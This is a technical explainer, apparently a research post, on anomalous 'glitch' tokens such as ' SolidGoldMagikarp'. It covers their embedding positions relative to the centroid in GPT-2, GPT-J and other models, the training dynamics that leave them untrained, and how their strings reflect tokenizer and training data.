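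"quickShip" appears to come from the same sort of code, yet it is one of the tokens nearest to the centroid. Its index is 39,752, close to those of "isSpecialOrderable" (39,755) and "inventoryQuantity" (39,756). BPE adds the most frequent pairs first, so tokens with neighbouring indices were about equally common in the tokenizer's training text when they were created. Three strings with much the same origin are therefore at opposite ends of the ranking. The model may have seen some of them a few times in training and others never, but we can't confirm this from the distances.

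The far tokens also include the endings of ordinary words, such as "theless", "lihood", "terday" and "ngth". These may be rarer than they look, even though most readers would dismiss them as false alarms. For example, "terday" is a step towards " yesterday", and once the whole word has its own token, the ending is seldom used, like "es" in the toy vocabulary. Another far token, "enegger", is on Rumbelow and Watkins's separate list of tokens that merely confused the GPT-3 models.

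The tokens farthest from the centroid in GPT-J look more ordinary. The readable ones include "gif", "kids", "cheat", "caps" and "journal", and none of them is on the list of about 140 candidates. All 37 readable tokens among the 50 nearest the centroid are on the list. This match is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the list began with tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins had found near the centroid. But they later extended it by testing the whole vocabulary, and that test could have added "gif" or "kids" if GPT-3 had failed to repeat them.

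Not all of GPT-J's problem tokens are close to the centroid either. The 50 nearest tokens include 37 candidates, so about 100 others must lie farther out. *Mapping the semantic void* reports that some glitch tokens are farther from the centroid than average. It also claims that glitch tokens make up the vast majority of the tokens whose distances differ most from the average. This can be true even though GPT-J's farthest tokens look harmless, because the tokens that differ most from the average are the nearest ones, which are 0.94 closer than average, while the farthest token is only 0.31 farther.

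One could therefore avoid choosing an end by sorting tokens by the absolute difference between their distance and the average distance. This would put the tokens nearest the centroid first in GPT-J and the farthest tokens first in GPT-2 XL, which is correct for both models. It would work less well for GPT-2 small, where the first six places would go to tokens far from the centroid, including "SPONSORED", "Reviewer" and "yip". The control characters and unused bytes, which lie at nearly the same distance as each other, would come after them.

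### Other models

Nielsen and colleagues give indirect evidence that strange tokens are often central in other models. They measured the Euclidean distances between output embeddings within each of five models, and counted a token as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. In every model the top hubs were mostly what they call "junk" tokens. Pythia's were long runs of spaces with line breaks, and OLMo's were the beginnings of English words, such as "remn", "glimp" and "supernat". OPT's included two control characters and a dummy entry, "madeupword0000", while Mistral's included pieces of the Russian names of months.

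Hubs did not tend to be frequent tokens, and most of Pythia's hubs never occurred in the text sample the study used to count frequencies. The study did not measure distance from the centroid. In Pythia and OPT, distances between tokens are similar, so being a hub is good evidence of being near the centre. The evidence is weaker in OLMo, Mistral and Llama, where some tokens are very close together and one could become a hub within a dense clump away from the centre.

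*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) ran k-means on the embeddings of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model and found that most glitch tokens lay close to one another. This doesn't show whether they lie near the centroid or far from it, because problem tokens cluster near the centroid in GPT-J and seem to cluster far from it in GPT-2 XL.

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate these distances for GPT-3, the model with the most striking misbehaviour, because OpenAI has not published its embeddings. Watkins tried to infer the positions of GPT-3's tokens from its answers. He first placed artificial embeddings at chosen distances from GPT-J's centroid and asked GPT-J to define them. At the centroid, its definition was "a person who is not a member of a group", and such definitions became less common farther out. When he asked GPT-3 to define real glitch tokens, seven of the eleven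 answers he printed described a person who is not something, such as "not a Christian" for " Adinida".

Watkins concluded that some of these tokens may be at unusual distances from GPT-3's centroid too. The similarity is curious but doesn't settle the matter, because he chose the examples and GPT-J produced definitions about group membership at almost every distance, including that of ordinary tokens. GPT-3 also defined "inventoryQuantity" as a small round ornament, and in GPT-J small round things were most typical of points farther out than any real token.

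Problem tokens therefore lie farthest from the centroid in only some models, although the far end has attracted attention in gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. An analyst can find out which end to start from in a new model by looking up a few tokens that are certain to be untrained. If the vocabulary has a token for every byte, the tokens for the 13 bytes that UTF-8 never uses can be used for this. In all three of Rumbelow and Watkins's models, these tokens appear at the same end of the ranking as " TheNitrome".

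## Why do rarely seen tokens end up where they do?

If a token never occurs in the training text, its embedding can stay where it started, shrink towards the origin, or move in the same direction as those of all the other unused tokens. Which happens depends on the matrix the embedding is in and on the training settings. These effects explain why the embeddings of untrained tokens gather in one place, but only partly explain why that place is near the centroid in some models and far from it in others.

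### The push on output embeddings

At every position in the training text, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model to make the correct token more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, −log *p*ₜ, where *p*ₜ is the probability of the correct token *t*. Because the probabilities come from softmax, the loss equals

−logitₜ + log[exp(logit₁) + exp(logit₂) + … + exp(logit_N)]

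The gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in an embedding. Raising token *i*'s logit increases the second term at a rate of *p*ᵢ. If *i* is the correct token, it also reduces the first term at a rate of 1. The logit is *h* · *u*ᵢ, so the gradient for the output embedding *u*ᵢ is a multiple of the hidden state *h*:

- (*p*ᵢ − 1) *h* if *i* is the correct token
- *p*ᵢ *h* if it is any other token

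Gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the embedding. This moves the correct token's embedding towards the hidden state and every other token's embedding directly away from it.

In the earlier example, "tea" was at (1, 1), "tax" at (−1, 0) and the hidden state at (2, 1), and the model gave "tax" a probability of only 0.7 per cent. Suppose "tax" was the correct token and the learning rate is 0.1. Then "tax" moves by 0.1 × 0.993 × (2, 1), or about (0.20, 0.10), and "tea" moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the same hidden state occurred again, the model would give "tax" a probability of 1.8 per cent.

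A token that never appears in training is never the correct one, so its embedding only moves away from hidden states. Researchers call this the "common enemy effect", because each correct token pushes all the others in the same direction. The push on each token is proportional to its probability, so it weakens as the model learns not to predict the unused token. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, an average token starts with a probability of about 0.00002. Once an unused token's logit has fallen by 10 relative to the others, its probability and the push on it are both about 22,000 times smaller.

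As a working hypothesis, Land and Bartolo expect untrained tokens to move away from the model's average final hidden state and so end up pointing in a similar direction. They suggest this could serve to give unused tokens very negative logits in any context, which would happen if every hidden state contains the same constant component and the output embeddings of those tokens point against it.

BERT, a Google model from 2018, provides some support for this explanation. Its vocabulary contains 994 placeholder tokens that never appeared in training, either as inputs or as correct answers. A group of 1,000 rare tokens has an average cosine similarity of 0.63 to these placeholders, compared with 0.27 for a group of very common ones. So the rare tokens are closer in direction than the common ones to tokens that received only the push.

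### Why the centroid moves away from the origin

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that the common enemy effect can't fully explain why the centroid of a trained model is so far from the origin. Although nearly the whole vocabulary moves the same way at every step, the movements cancel. The correct token moves by (1 − *p*ₜ) *h* and each of the others by −*p*ᵢ *h*, all times the learning rate. The probabilities add up to 1, so the one large step towards the hidden state exactly balances all the small steps away from it. In the example with "tea" and "tax", the centroid stays at (0, 0.5).

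Under gradient descent, then, the output embeddings can all move while their centroid stays still. The usual algorithm, Adam, doesn't keep the centroid still. It divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradient, so parameters with small gradients move further than they otherwise would.

Rare tokens have small gradients most of the time. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured Adam's running averages of the squared gradients during training and found that they were roughly proportional to how often each token occurred. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam enlarges the rarer token's steps about 100 times more. The steps of all tokens then no longer add up to zero. For example, if Adam made the steps of "tax" ten times as large as those of "tea", the centroid of the two would move at every step.

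Their experiments support this explanation. The modified algorithm, Coupled Adam, uses one running average for the whole vocabulary, so the steps cancel again. It kept the centroid practically at the origin, while with ordinary Adam the centroid kept moving away. In the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, ordinary Adam left the centroid 1.10 from the origin after training on 5 billion tokens and 2.14 after 20 billion.

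The change of algorithm also reversed the relation between a token's frequency and its norm, even though the vocabulary, the architecture and the text stayed the same. More frequent tokens had shorter embeddings with ordinary Adam (correlations between −0.47 and −0.66 across the small models) and longer ones with Coupled Adam (between 0.77 and 0.87). Because the centroid is near the origin under Coupled Adam, rare tokens tend to be closer to the centroid than common ones. These correlations cover the entire vocabulary and depend heavily on the most common tokens, so we can't tell from them where the untrained tokens were.

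### Input embeddings and weight decay

This push does not act on the input embeddings of an untied model. The model looks up a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text. If the token never occurs, its embedding does not affect any prediction, so its gradient is always zero.

Without weight decay, an untrained token's embedding keeps its starting value. Developers normally choose small random starting values centred on zero, so these embeddings stay in a small cloud around the origin while the others move away.

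With weight decay, the embedding shrinks. In its usual form, weight decay multiplies every parameter by the same number, slightly less than 1, at each step:

new embedding = (1 − learning rate × decay rate) × old embedding

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay rate of 0.1, the multiplier is 0.99997. The embedding loses half its length about every 23,000 steps, and after 100,000 steps about 5 per cent remains (0.99997^100,000). Its direction doesn't change. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows the shrinking. If the learning rate averaged half its starting value, about 22 per cent of the length would remain after 100,000 steps.

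Weight decay affects rare tokens much less than tokens that never occur. At these settings, the embedding of a token that occurs once every 1,000 steps loses only 3 per cent of its length between occurrences, and Adam enlarges its update when the token occurs. This helps to separate tokens that never occur from those that occur occasionally.

Developers apply weight decay to embeddings in different ways, and Land and Bartolo found that this changes where the untrained tokens end up:

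| Model | Weight decay on input embeddings | Untrained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX and Pythia | Only for weights used in the current step | Short, but not close to zero |
| OLMo v1 | None | Not close to zero |
| OLMo v1.7 | All embeddings | Close to zero |

In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay doesn't shrink an unused token's embedding because the model never looks it up. The embedding's norm is still a fairly good way to identify the token, since the embedding started small. In OLMo v1, Land and Bartolo had to use the output embeddings to find under-trained tokens. They note that developers often don't document exactly how they apply weight decay, and say they know of no systematic comparison of these choices in recent language models.

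In a tied model, an unused token's vector gets no gradient as an input, but the output layer's gradient still pushes it at every step. It therefore moves from its starting value, unlike an unused input embedding in an untied model, which can stay there. If the token later appears in a prompt, the model receives a vector that training shaped only to keep the token's probability low.

### GPT-J

*Mapping the semantic void* has GPT-J define artificial embeddings, which is possible only if they are input embeddings, so the distances for GPT-J must come from its input matrix. GPT-J has separate input and output matrices, so the output push can't have moved its input embeddings.

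According to the post, investigators came to agree that the glitch tokens had hardly moved from their random starting values. This explanation fits the theory of untied models but not the measurements. Many of the anomalous tokens are almost at GPT-J's centroid. Tokens that stayed near the origin, or that weight decay pulled towards it, would be farther from the centroid than any actual token is.

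One possible explanation is that GPT-J's embedding layer had a bias, a constant vector added to every token's embedding. Tikhonov proposed this in a comment on the anomalous tokens and suggested that subtracting the bias would probably leave them with the smallest norms in the vocabulary.

The code provides some support for this. Xiao, in *Should gpt-j-6B model's embedding layer have bias?*, noticed that GPT-J's original training code builds the embedding layer from a general-purpose linear layer, which includes a bias by default. An early prototype by the owner of GPT-J's code repository has the same design (kingoflolz (2021), in *jax-sharded-transformer*). The version in the software library of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, uses a plain table without a bias, and Xiao asked whether this was a mistake in the conversion.

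A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds the bias *b*. The input here is a list with a 1 in the token's place and zeros everywhere else, so the multiplication picks out the token's own row, *w*ᵢ. The result is

*e*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ + *b*

Adding *b* to every row of the table converts such a model to a format without a bias and leaves its behaviour unchanged. An untrained token's original row is small, either because it started small or because weight decay shrank it, so its converted row is almost exactly *b*. If the trained rows point in many different directions and average to nearly zero, the centroid is also close to *b*, and all the untrained tokens are therefore close to the centroid.

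This would explain why GPT-J's centroid is so far from the origin, which the output push can't explain for an untied input matrix. It would also explain why the anomalous tokens are practically in the same place and why their norms are close to the centroid's. Subtracting the bias would leave these tokens with the smallest norms, as Tikhonov suggested.

The explanation is still a conjecture. The prototype is not the final training code, and neither source establishes that the conversion added a bias to the rows. The conversion could have dropped the bias instead, but then the converted model would receive different inputs from those it was trained on and would probably work badly.

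The 143 padding rows at the end of GPT-J's matrix provide a simple check of the conjecture. They should have stayed small during training, and the conversion should have added the bias to them too, so finding them next to the centroid would give the conjecture some support. If they are near the origin instead, the conjecture is probably wrong.

### The Interior Conjecture

According to the Interior Conjecture, models fail to repeat the anomalous tokens because the embeddings of these tokens lie inside the convex hull of the others, which makes it impossible for the model to rank them first. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

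The proof is short. A point inside the hull is a weighted average of other points, with positive weights that add up to 1:

*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*u*ₖ

Taking the dot product of both sides with any hidden state *h* shows that the token's logit is the same weighted average of the other tokens' logits. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so some other token always has a logit at least as high. In the earlier toy example, the token at (3, 0) is in the middle of the other four, so its logit is always the average of theirs.

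Demeter and colleagues had already described this effect in *Stolen Probability* (2020), a study of older language models. They found that words their algorithm identified as interior had much lower maximum probabilities than randomly selected words.

A test on GPT-J used 3 million random directions in place of hidden states and recorded which token scored highest for each. The average token came first about 60 times, but 510 of the 50,257 tokens never did. These 510 made up 1 per cent of the vocabulary but included 64 per cent of the anomalous tokens (85 of 133). The other 425 were not on the anomalous list, and many of them were common characters.

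It is unclear which of GPT-J's two matrices the test used, and this matters because the proof concerns output embeddings. If the test used the input matrix, the result follows directly from the distances. By the earlier Gaussian estimate, the winning token in a random direction should be about 0.066 ahead of the centroid. A token 0.06 from the centroid can't be more than 0.06 ahead of it in any direction, so it would almost never win. The test would then have just found the near outliers again, and would not show which tokens GPT-J can produce.

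If the test used the output matrix, the difficulty is that the proof leaves out the separate constant GPT-J adds to each token's logit. A token inside the hull can still have the highest logit if its constant is high enough. This could be how GPT-J produces the common characters that never won in the test. Another possibility is that real hidden states, unlike random directions, favour these characters.

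Random sampling also can't prove that a token is inside the hull. In thousands of dimensions, a token can score highest in a range of directions so narrow that 3 million samples all miss it. An exact check has to search for such a direction for each token. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports running code by Grivas and colleagues on two language models and finding no word that couldn't rank first. It also cites their finding that such words are rare in modern models of the same general type as GPT-J.

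The conjecture leaves much of the strange behaviour unexplained even where it holds. It concerns only which token is most probable, so a model that samples its next token from the probabilities could still produce an interior token. It also doesn't explain why a model would misread such a token in a prompt, because that depends on the input embedding.

### The two GPT-2 models

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL both have tied embeddings and use the same vocabulary, yet the anomalous tokens are near the centroid in GPT-2 small and far from it in GPT-2 XL. Shrinking towards the origin can't explain the tokens' position in GPT-2 small, because they are closer to the centroid (1.53) than the origin is (2.05).

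It probably doesn't explain the far tokens in GPT-2 XL either. They could be at the origin only if the centroid were about 3.3 from it, which is 0.88 times the average embedding norm. That ratio is only 0.52 in GPT-2 small and 0.55 in GPT-2 medium.

The output push is a better candidate because it acts on all untrained tokens alike, which explains why they are nearly the same distance from the centroid within each model. It can also put them at either end of the ranking, depending on how varied the hidden states are.

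As a one-dimensional example, suppose two trained tokens are fixed at 1 and −1, so their centroid is 0, and an untrained token starts at 0.5. If the hidden state is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, training pushes the untrained token left in the first case and right in the second. The token's probability is 35 per cent when the hidden state is 1 but only 16 per cent when it is −1, so the push to the left is stronger. The token moves left until the two pushes balance at 0, the centroid.

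Now suppose the hidden state is 1 more often than −1. The pushes to the left are then more frequent, and the untrained token moves past the centroid:

| Share of hidden states equal to 1 | Final position of the untrained token | Distance compared with the trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 | At the centroid |
| 75 per cent | −0.7 | Closer |
| 95 per cent | −2.1 | About twice as far |

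The same push therefore moves an untrained token to the centroid when hidden states point equally in all directions, and away from it when most of them point in a similar direction. If GPT-2 XL's hidden states had a stronger common direction than GPT-2 small's, its anomalous tokens would end up farther from the centroid. The example is simplified, because in real training the other tokens and the hidden states also change, and training may stop before the pushes balance.

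Differences in the training settings could also be responsible. The Coupled Adam experiments show that the way an algorithm scales its steps can reverse the order of common and rare tokens. Weight decay and the starting values also affect where a token ends up. The finished embeddings don't show how much each factor contributed.

Both GPT-2 models are public, so the role of the hidden states can be tested directly. An analyst could run the same text through each model, average the final hidden states, and compare that average with the direction from the centroid to the tokens for the 13 bytes that UTF-8 never uses. If the explanation is right, these tokens should lie in roughly the opposite direction to the average hidden state, and the hidden states should vary less around their average in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-2 small. Finding out how the difference between the models arose would require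 training tied models of both sizes under controlled settings and tracking the unused tokens from the first step.

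## What do the outliers share, and where did their strings come from?

Most confirmed problem tokens, like " SolidGoldMagikarp", seem to have been frequent as strings in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare or absent as tokens in the text used to train the model. This can happen because the string is missing from the training text, or because it occurs there only inside a longer string that has its own token.

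The strings do not share a meaning. Of the 19 tokens nearest GPT-J's centroid on the list that Rumbelow and Watkins published, ten are bytes that never occur in properly encoded text. The other nine come from seven unrelated sources:

- the game Kerbal Space Program (" attRot")
- the game Rocket League ("PsyNetMessage")
- software for the game store Steam ("EStreamFrame")
- a counting contest on Reddit (" SolidGoldMagikarp", "GoldMagikarp" and " Adinida")
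- a Reddit bot ("StreamerBot")
- a web shop ("oreAndOnline")
- the text-sharing site Pastebin ("embedreportprint")

### Where the strings came from

The usernames come from r/counting, a section of Reddit whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments, and a leaderboard lists their names. Six of them have tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " RandomRedditorWithNo", " Smartstocks", " Adinida" and " davidjl". The last user's full name is davidjl123, but GPT-2's tokenizer never puts letters and digits in the same token.

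The numbers around these names may explain why ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". If so, the token appeared in the model's training data at least a few times, which would make it under-trained but not untrained.

Games and bots produce large amounts of repetitive text. " externalToEVA" is a property in the files of Kerbal Space Program, a game about building spacecraft (an EVA is a spacewalk). Investigators traced ten tokens to this game, some to a saved game that a player uploaded with a bug report. "StreamerBot" is part of "TPPStreamerBot", a bot for Twitch Plays Pokémon, a game that viewers played together online. The bot copied the host's chat messages to a live feed on Reddit. Its creator recognised the name on the list of anomalous tokens and explained this in a comment.

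"InstoreAndOnline" comes from a web shop's template, where "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" describes how customers can buy a product. Investigators found it in the source code of a page that seems to sell an ivory dress, along with "quickShip", "isSpecialOrderable" and "inventoryQuantity". A template repeats the same field names for every product, so one large shop can make those names very common.

Other strings came from copying text from web pages. "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" is a row of six links on Pastebin (raw, download, clone, embed, report, print) without the spaces. The vocabulary also has tokens for long runs of "ÃÂ", which appear when software repeatedly misreads a text's encoding.

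Control characters and unused bytes are in the vocabulary only because GPT-2's version of BPE starts from single bytes. They didn't have to be frequent to be included, so their presence is not evidence about the tokenizer's training text. Land and Bartolo found that some developers leave the unused bytes out.

A common source can make tokens seem to share a theme. " Leilan", "Mechdragon", "Skydragon" and several Japanese strings all come from Puzzle & Dragons, a mobile game full of dragons and gods. GPT-3 often wrote about gods when prompted with such tokens, which led some readers to look for a hidden meaning in the whole list.

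A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post gave GPT-3 the list of tokens, called it a coded language that something had invented to describe itself, and asked for a sentence in it. GPT-3's answer began "I am a powerful being". The same prompt without any tokens produced "I am a sentient being", so most of the answer probably came from the wording of the request rather than from the tokens.

### Nested families

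Many of the strange tokens are pieces of other strange tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins list 14 such families, and the one from Pastebin has five members. BPE built it in five merges:

1. "report" and "print" became "reportprint" (token 30,897).
2. "embed" and "reportprint" became "embedreportprint" (token 30,898).
3. "clone" and "embedreportprint" became "cloneembedreportprint".
4. "raw" and "download" became "rawdownload" (token 30,905).
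5. "rawdownload" and "cloneembedreportprint" became the full string.

These merges came close together because BPE always merges the most frequent pair. Suppose the row of links occurs 1,000 times in the tokenizer's training text, and "report" and "print" appear side by side nowhere else. When BPE merges them, no remaining pair occurs more than 1,000 times. "embed" comes before every "reportprint", so the pair "embed" and "reportprint" also occurs 1,000 times and is now among the most frequent. The same happens after each merge until the whole string is one token.

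After the last merge, all 1,000 occurrences have become the full token, and the four shorter tokens no longer occur anywhere, like "es" in the earlier toy vocabulary. *LiteToken* (2026) calls such tokens "intermediate merge residues".

Neighbouring token numbers are therefore a sign that a piece hardly ever occurs alone. " TheNitrome" is token 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090. "GoldMagikarp" (42,202) and " SolidGoldMagikarp" (43,453) are further apart, probably because the username often follows a slash, as in "u/SolidGoldMagikarp". The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" begins with a space, so the tokenizer can't use it after a slash and still uses "GoldMagikarp" there. The longer string is less frequent than the shorter one as a result, so BPE merges it later.

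A piece can also fall out of use when several longer tokens contain it. " practition" is token 17,629, while " practitioners" is 24,068 and " practitioner" is 32,110. The piece was frequent early on because it occurred in both words, but once both had their own tokens, it almost never appeared on its own. A search for neighbouring token numbers would miss this case.

Searching a tokenizer for long tokens nested inside even longer ones can reveal candidates even when the model's embeddings are secret. Land and Bartolo searched the published tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude 2 this way and found pairs such as "TrileptonPatTuple" and "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Claude 2.1 had trouble with some of the shorter tokens in these pairs.

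### Leftover pieces and missing strings

In the two GPT-2 models that Rumbelow and Watkins ranked, the readable tokens at the anomalous end are all leftover pieces of longer tokens. The 21 tokens nearest the centroid of GPT-2 small include three readable strings: " externalToEVA", "quickShip" and " TheNitrome". The 20 farthest from the centroid of GPT-2 XL include five: "rawdownload", "embedreportprint", "reportprint", " RandomRedditor" and " TheNitrome". The rest of both lists consists of control characters and bytes.

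The full strings, such as " TheNitromeFan" and " RandomRedditorWithNo", are missing from these two short lists. Their absence suggests that some of the strange strings appeared in GPT-2's training data, but only as complete tokens. GPT-2's most extreme outliers can therefore be untrained even if the tokenizer and the model learned from the same text.

In GPT-J, by contrast, four of the nine readable tokens nearest the centroid are pieces of longer tokens. The other five (" attRot", "EStreamFrame", " SolidGoldMagikarp", "PsyNetMessage" and " Adinida") are complete strings that don't appear in any longer token, so merging can't explain why they would be untrained. These strings were probably rare or absent in GPT-J's training text.

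Land and Bartolo's results fit this pattern. Their examples for GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL are all pieces, while those for GPT-J and Phi-2 include " SolidGoldMagikarp". But they chose the examples by hand, so this is only weak support.

### Counts in OpenWebText

OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, but OpenWebText gives an idea of how often each token occurred in it. One investigator tokenized all 20,610 OpenWebText files and recorded which ones contained each token. Many of the known problem tokens were among the rarest. The table gives some examples, with total occurrences where the investigator reported them.

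| Token | Files | Occurrences | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "EStreamFrame" | 0 | 0 | Steam software |
| "EngineDebug" | 3 | 303 | Error log from a game |
| "catentry" | 4 | 456 | Web-shop template |
| "UCHIJ" | 5 | 880 | Minecraft crash reports |
| "@#&" | 25 | 3,331 | Script for a Minecraft add-on |
| "ÃÂ" repeated 32 times | 26 | 9,468 | Old comments on archive.org |

Most of these tokens are not especially rare, but their occurrences are concentrated in a few places. A single file contains 3,299 of the 3,331 occurrences of "@#&", and most of the other 32 are censored swear words. BPE counts only how often a pair occurs, so a string repeated thousands of times in one place can become a token. Such a token appears in very few contexts during training. "UCHIJ", for example, is always followed by "AAAA", so the model cannot learn how to use it anywhere else.

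Among the leftover pieces, by contrast, " practition" occurs in 13 files, mostly in misspellings such as "practitioneers" and unusual forms such as "practitioning".

A token that never appears in OpenWebText may still have been in GPT-2's training text. OpenWebText doesn't contain "assetsadobe", but GPT-2 continued that string with the rest of a web address for photographs on nature.org, a conservation charity's website. It doesn't contain "cffffcc" either, but GPT-2 almost always completed that string as "cffffcc00", a colour code that appears in text from the game World of Warcraft. GPT-2 could hardly have produced these continuations without training on the strings, so the original training text must have included pages that the OpenWebText recreation lacks.

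Rarity doesn't explain every suspected anomalous token either. The string ".[", a borderline case, occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, mostly in Wikipedia references, so any difficulty models have with it must have another cause.

### StarCoder2

The clearest evidence comes from StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, because its developers published the tokenizer's training text. Land and Bartolo used that text to trace several under-trained tokens to single documents.

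Several long tokens came from a document that demonstrates how long variable names can be in the programming language Java. It repeats a name made of the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum dolor", with "ipsum" misspelled as "ipum". A file of encoded data produced tokens such as "BjKPZFq". A list of solutions to a word game, sorted by dialect, produced "Ostschwizertütsch", the name of a group of Swiss German dialects.

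In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) examined one of the placeholder tokens, number 48,263. They drew its merge tree, which shows the shorter tokens that BPE merged to build it, and found that many of those shorter tokens also looked under-trained. The misspelling makes them useless even for other projects that contain the same placeholder text. So a single document can add many tokens to the vocabulary.

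Of the 2 per cent of StarCoder2's vocabulary that looked most under-trained, 44 per cent were names of variables and functions, or parts of them. In Qwen2.5 Coder, 93 per cent of the suspicious tokens were words or characters from non-Latin scripts. Qwen's vocabulary is three times as large as StarCoder2's and covers many more languages. The typical origin of problem tokens therefore depends on the vocabulary, and GPT-2's usernames and web-shop codes are not a general pattern.

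To test whether strings concentrated in a few sources cause the problem, Chizhov and colleagues trained a tokenizer on 36,052 code files and counted how many software projects contained each merged string. They then trained a small model with the tokenizer, and most of the strings that occurred in only a few projects looked under-trained. For example, "PHPFHIR" came from a single project, and "chordie" came from a collection of guitar tools. Some of these tokens were among the first 5,000 merges, so even an early token can come from a single source.

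The tokenizer's files were a random sample of the model's training data, so the mismatch can arise even when both contain the same kind of text. The full data set had 14.4 million files, 400 times as many as the sample. If a string occurs in only one file and that file is in the sample, the string is about 400 times as frequent in the tokenizer's training text as in the model's.

The researchers then changed BPE to skip any merge found in fewer than a set number of projects, and tested the resulting vocabularies on newer code outside the training data. For Java, ordinary BPE produced 19,585 tokens that occurred at least once in the new code. Skipping merges found in fewer than 20 projects raised the number to 20,741 with a vocabulary of the same size. For Python, the number rose from 17,208 to 17,932. These gains are only 4 to 6 per cent, and thousands of tokens remained unused in both languages,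 so concentration in a few projects explains only part of the waste.

### The same text with a different vocabulary

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX 20B were both trained on the Pile, but GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary, while GPT-NeoX 20B uses one built from the Pile. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 times as many problem tokens in GPT-J as in GPT-NeoX 20B. The table also shows their results for other models.

| Model | Vocabulary | Training text | Confirmed |
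|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | From the Pile | The Pile | 10 of 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | From the Pile | The Pile | 14 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | From the Pile | A different collection | 178 of 993 |
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2's | GPT-2's | 49 of 999 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | GPT-2's | 67 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | A different collection | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2's | The Pile | 200 of 999 |

Model size is unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. GPT-NeoX is more than three times as large, and a larger model might be better at repeating rare tokens, but Pythia 6.7B is about the same size as GPT-J and has only 14 confirmed problem tokens. Pythia and GPT-J were both trained on the Pile, but only Pythia uses the vocabulary built from it.

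The rows for GPT-2's vocabulary support the same conclusion. The two GPT-2 models have fewer problem tokens than Phi-2 and GPT-J. Land and Bartolo attribute this to the later models' training text differing more from the text used to train the tokenizer. This comparison is less precise because GPT-2 has tied embeddings and they had to rank its tokens by a different measure.

Like GPT-J, GPT-3 used GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on a different mix of text. This may be why it had so much trouble with complete strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp".

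Extending an inherited vocabulary can make the problem worse. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models add about 50,000 tokens to an OpenAI vocabulary of about 100,000. In the 32-billion-parameter version, Land and Bartolo confirmed 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens they tested as anomalous. The additions include archaic Chinese characters and valid Korean syllables that never occur in normal writing.

### What the strings reveal about the data

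If BPE created a token, its string must have been frequent in the tokenizer's training text. This is the firmest conclusion an analyst can draw from a vocabulary, and it applies to both r/counting usernames and the Chinese spam phrases in OpenAI's newer vocabulary. It doesn't apply to the starting bytes or to tokens that developers added by hand. An analyst also can't infer how many documents contained the string, since the StarCoder2 examples show that one can be enough.

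An untrained embedding suggests that the model rarely or never received the token in training. For a complete string, this usually means the string was missing from the training text. For a leftover piece such as " TheNitrome", it is much weaker evidence that the string was missing, because the text could have contained " TheNitromeFan" thousands of times without the model ever receiving the shorter token.

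Neither observation explains why a string went missing. The developers may have used a different collection of text, or a quality filter may have dropped pages with little ordinary prose. Such a filter could easily have dropped comments on r/counting, which are mostly bare numbers, but OpenAI has not confirmed that it removed them.

Routine clean-up can also remove a token without removing any documents. Land and Bartolo found that every ASCII control character except the line break appeared untrained in GPT-2, including the tab and the carriage return, which many ordinary files contain. They suspect the training text went through a normalisation step that users' prompts do not. For example, a program that replaces tabs with spaces would leave the tab token untrained.

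The strings " petertodd" and " gmaxwell" match the online handles of two Bitcoin developers. As a possible explanation, the owner of the second handle guessed that OpenAI had noticed a model making false claims about the two men and deliberately filtered out text about them. Nobody has produced evidence for this.

GPT-3's responses to the names also count against a complete removal. When a commenter prompted it for words associated with " gmaxwell", it returned "Cryptocurrency", "Blockchain" and "Bitcoin". For " SolidGoldMagikarp" it returned "Disperse", "Allocate" and "Circulate", which have nothing to do with the username. GPT-3 had apparently learned something about " gmaxwell" from its training text, though a filter that removed only some of the mentions could have left enough for that.

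## What can the far outliers of gpt-oss say about undisclosed training data?

The far outliers of gpt-oss are fairly good evidence that the model's training data included some Chinese gambling and adult-site phrases. They can't show which websites or files contained the phrases, and they give little information about how often the phrases occurred.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the training data only in general terms, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, filtered for harmful content. The vocabulary has 201,088 tokens. It is the one OpenAI has used since GPT-4o, plus tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. GPT-5 also uses the GPT-4o vocabulary, so an analyst who finds an odd token in gpt-oss can try it on GPT-5.

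### A short group and a long tail

Lennart Finke's *What does GPT-OSS tell us about OpenAI's training data?* (September 2025) measures the norm of every token's embedding, apparently in the 120b model. About 936 tokens have norms of around 2, and the largest norms are above 200.

The short group is almost certainly untrained. It consists of reserved entries, some single bytes, and one odd sequence of five bytes. The single bytes include 11 of the 13 that UTF-8 never uses.

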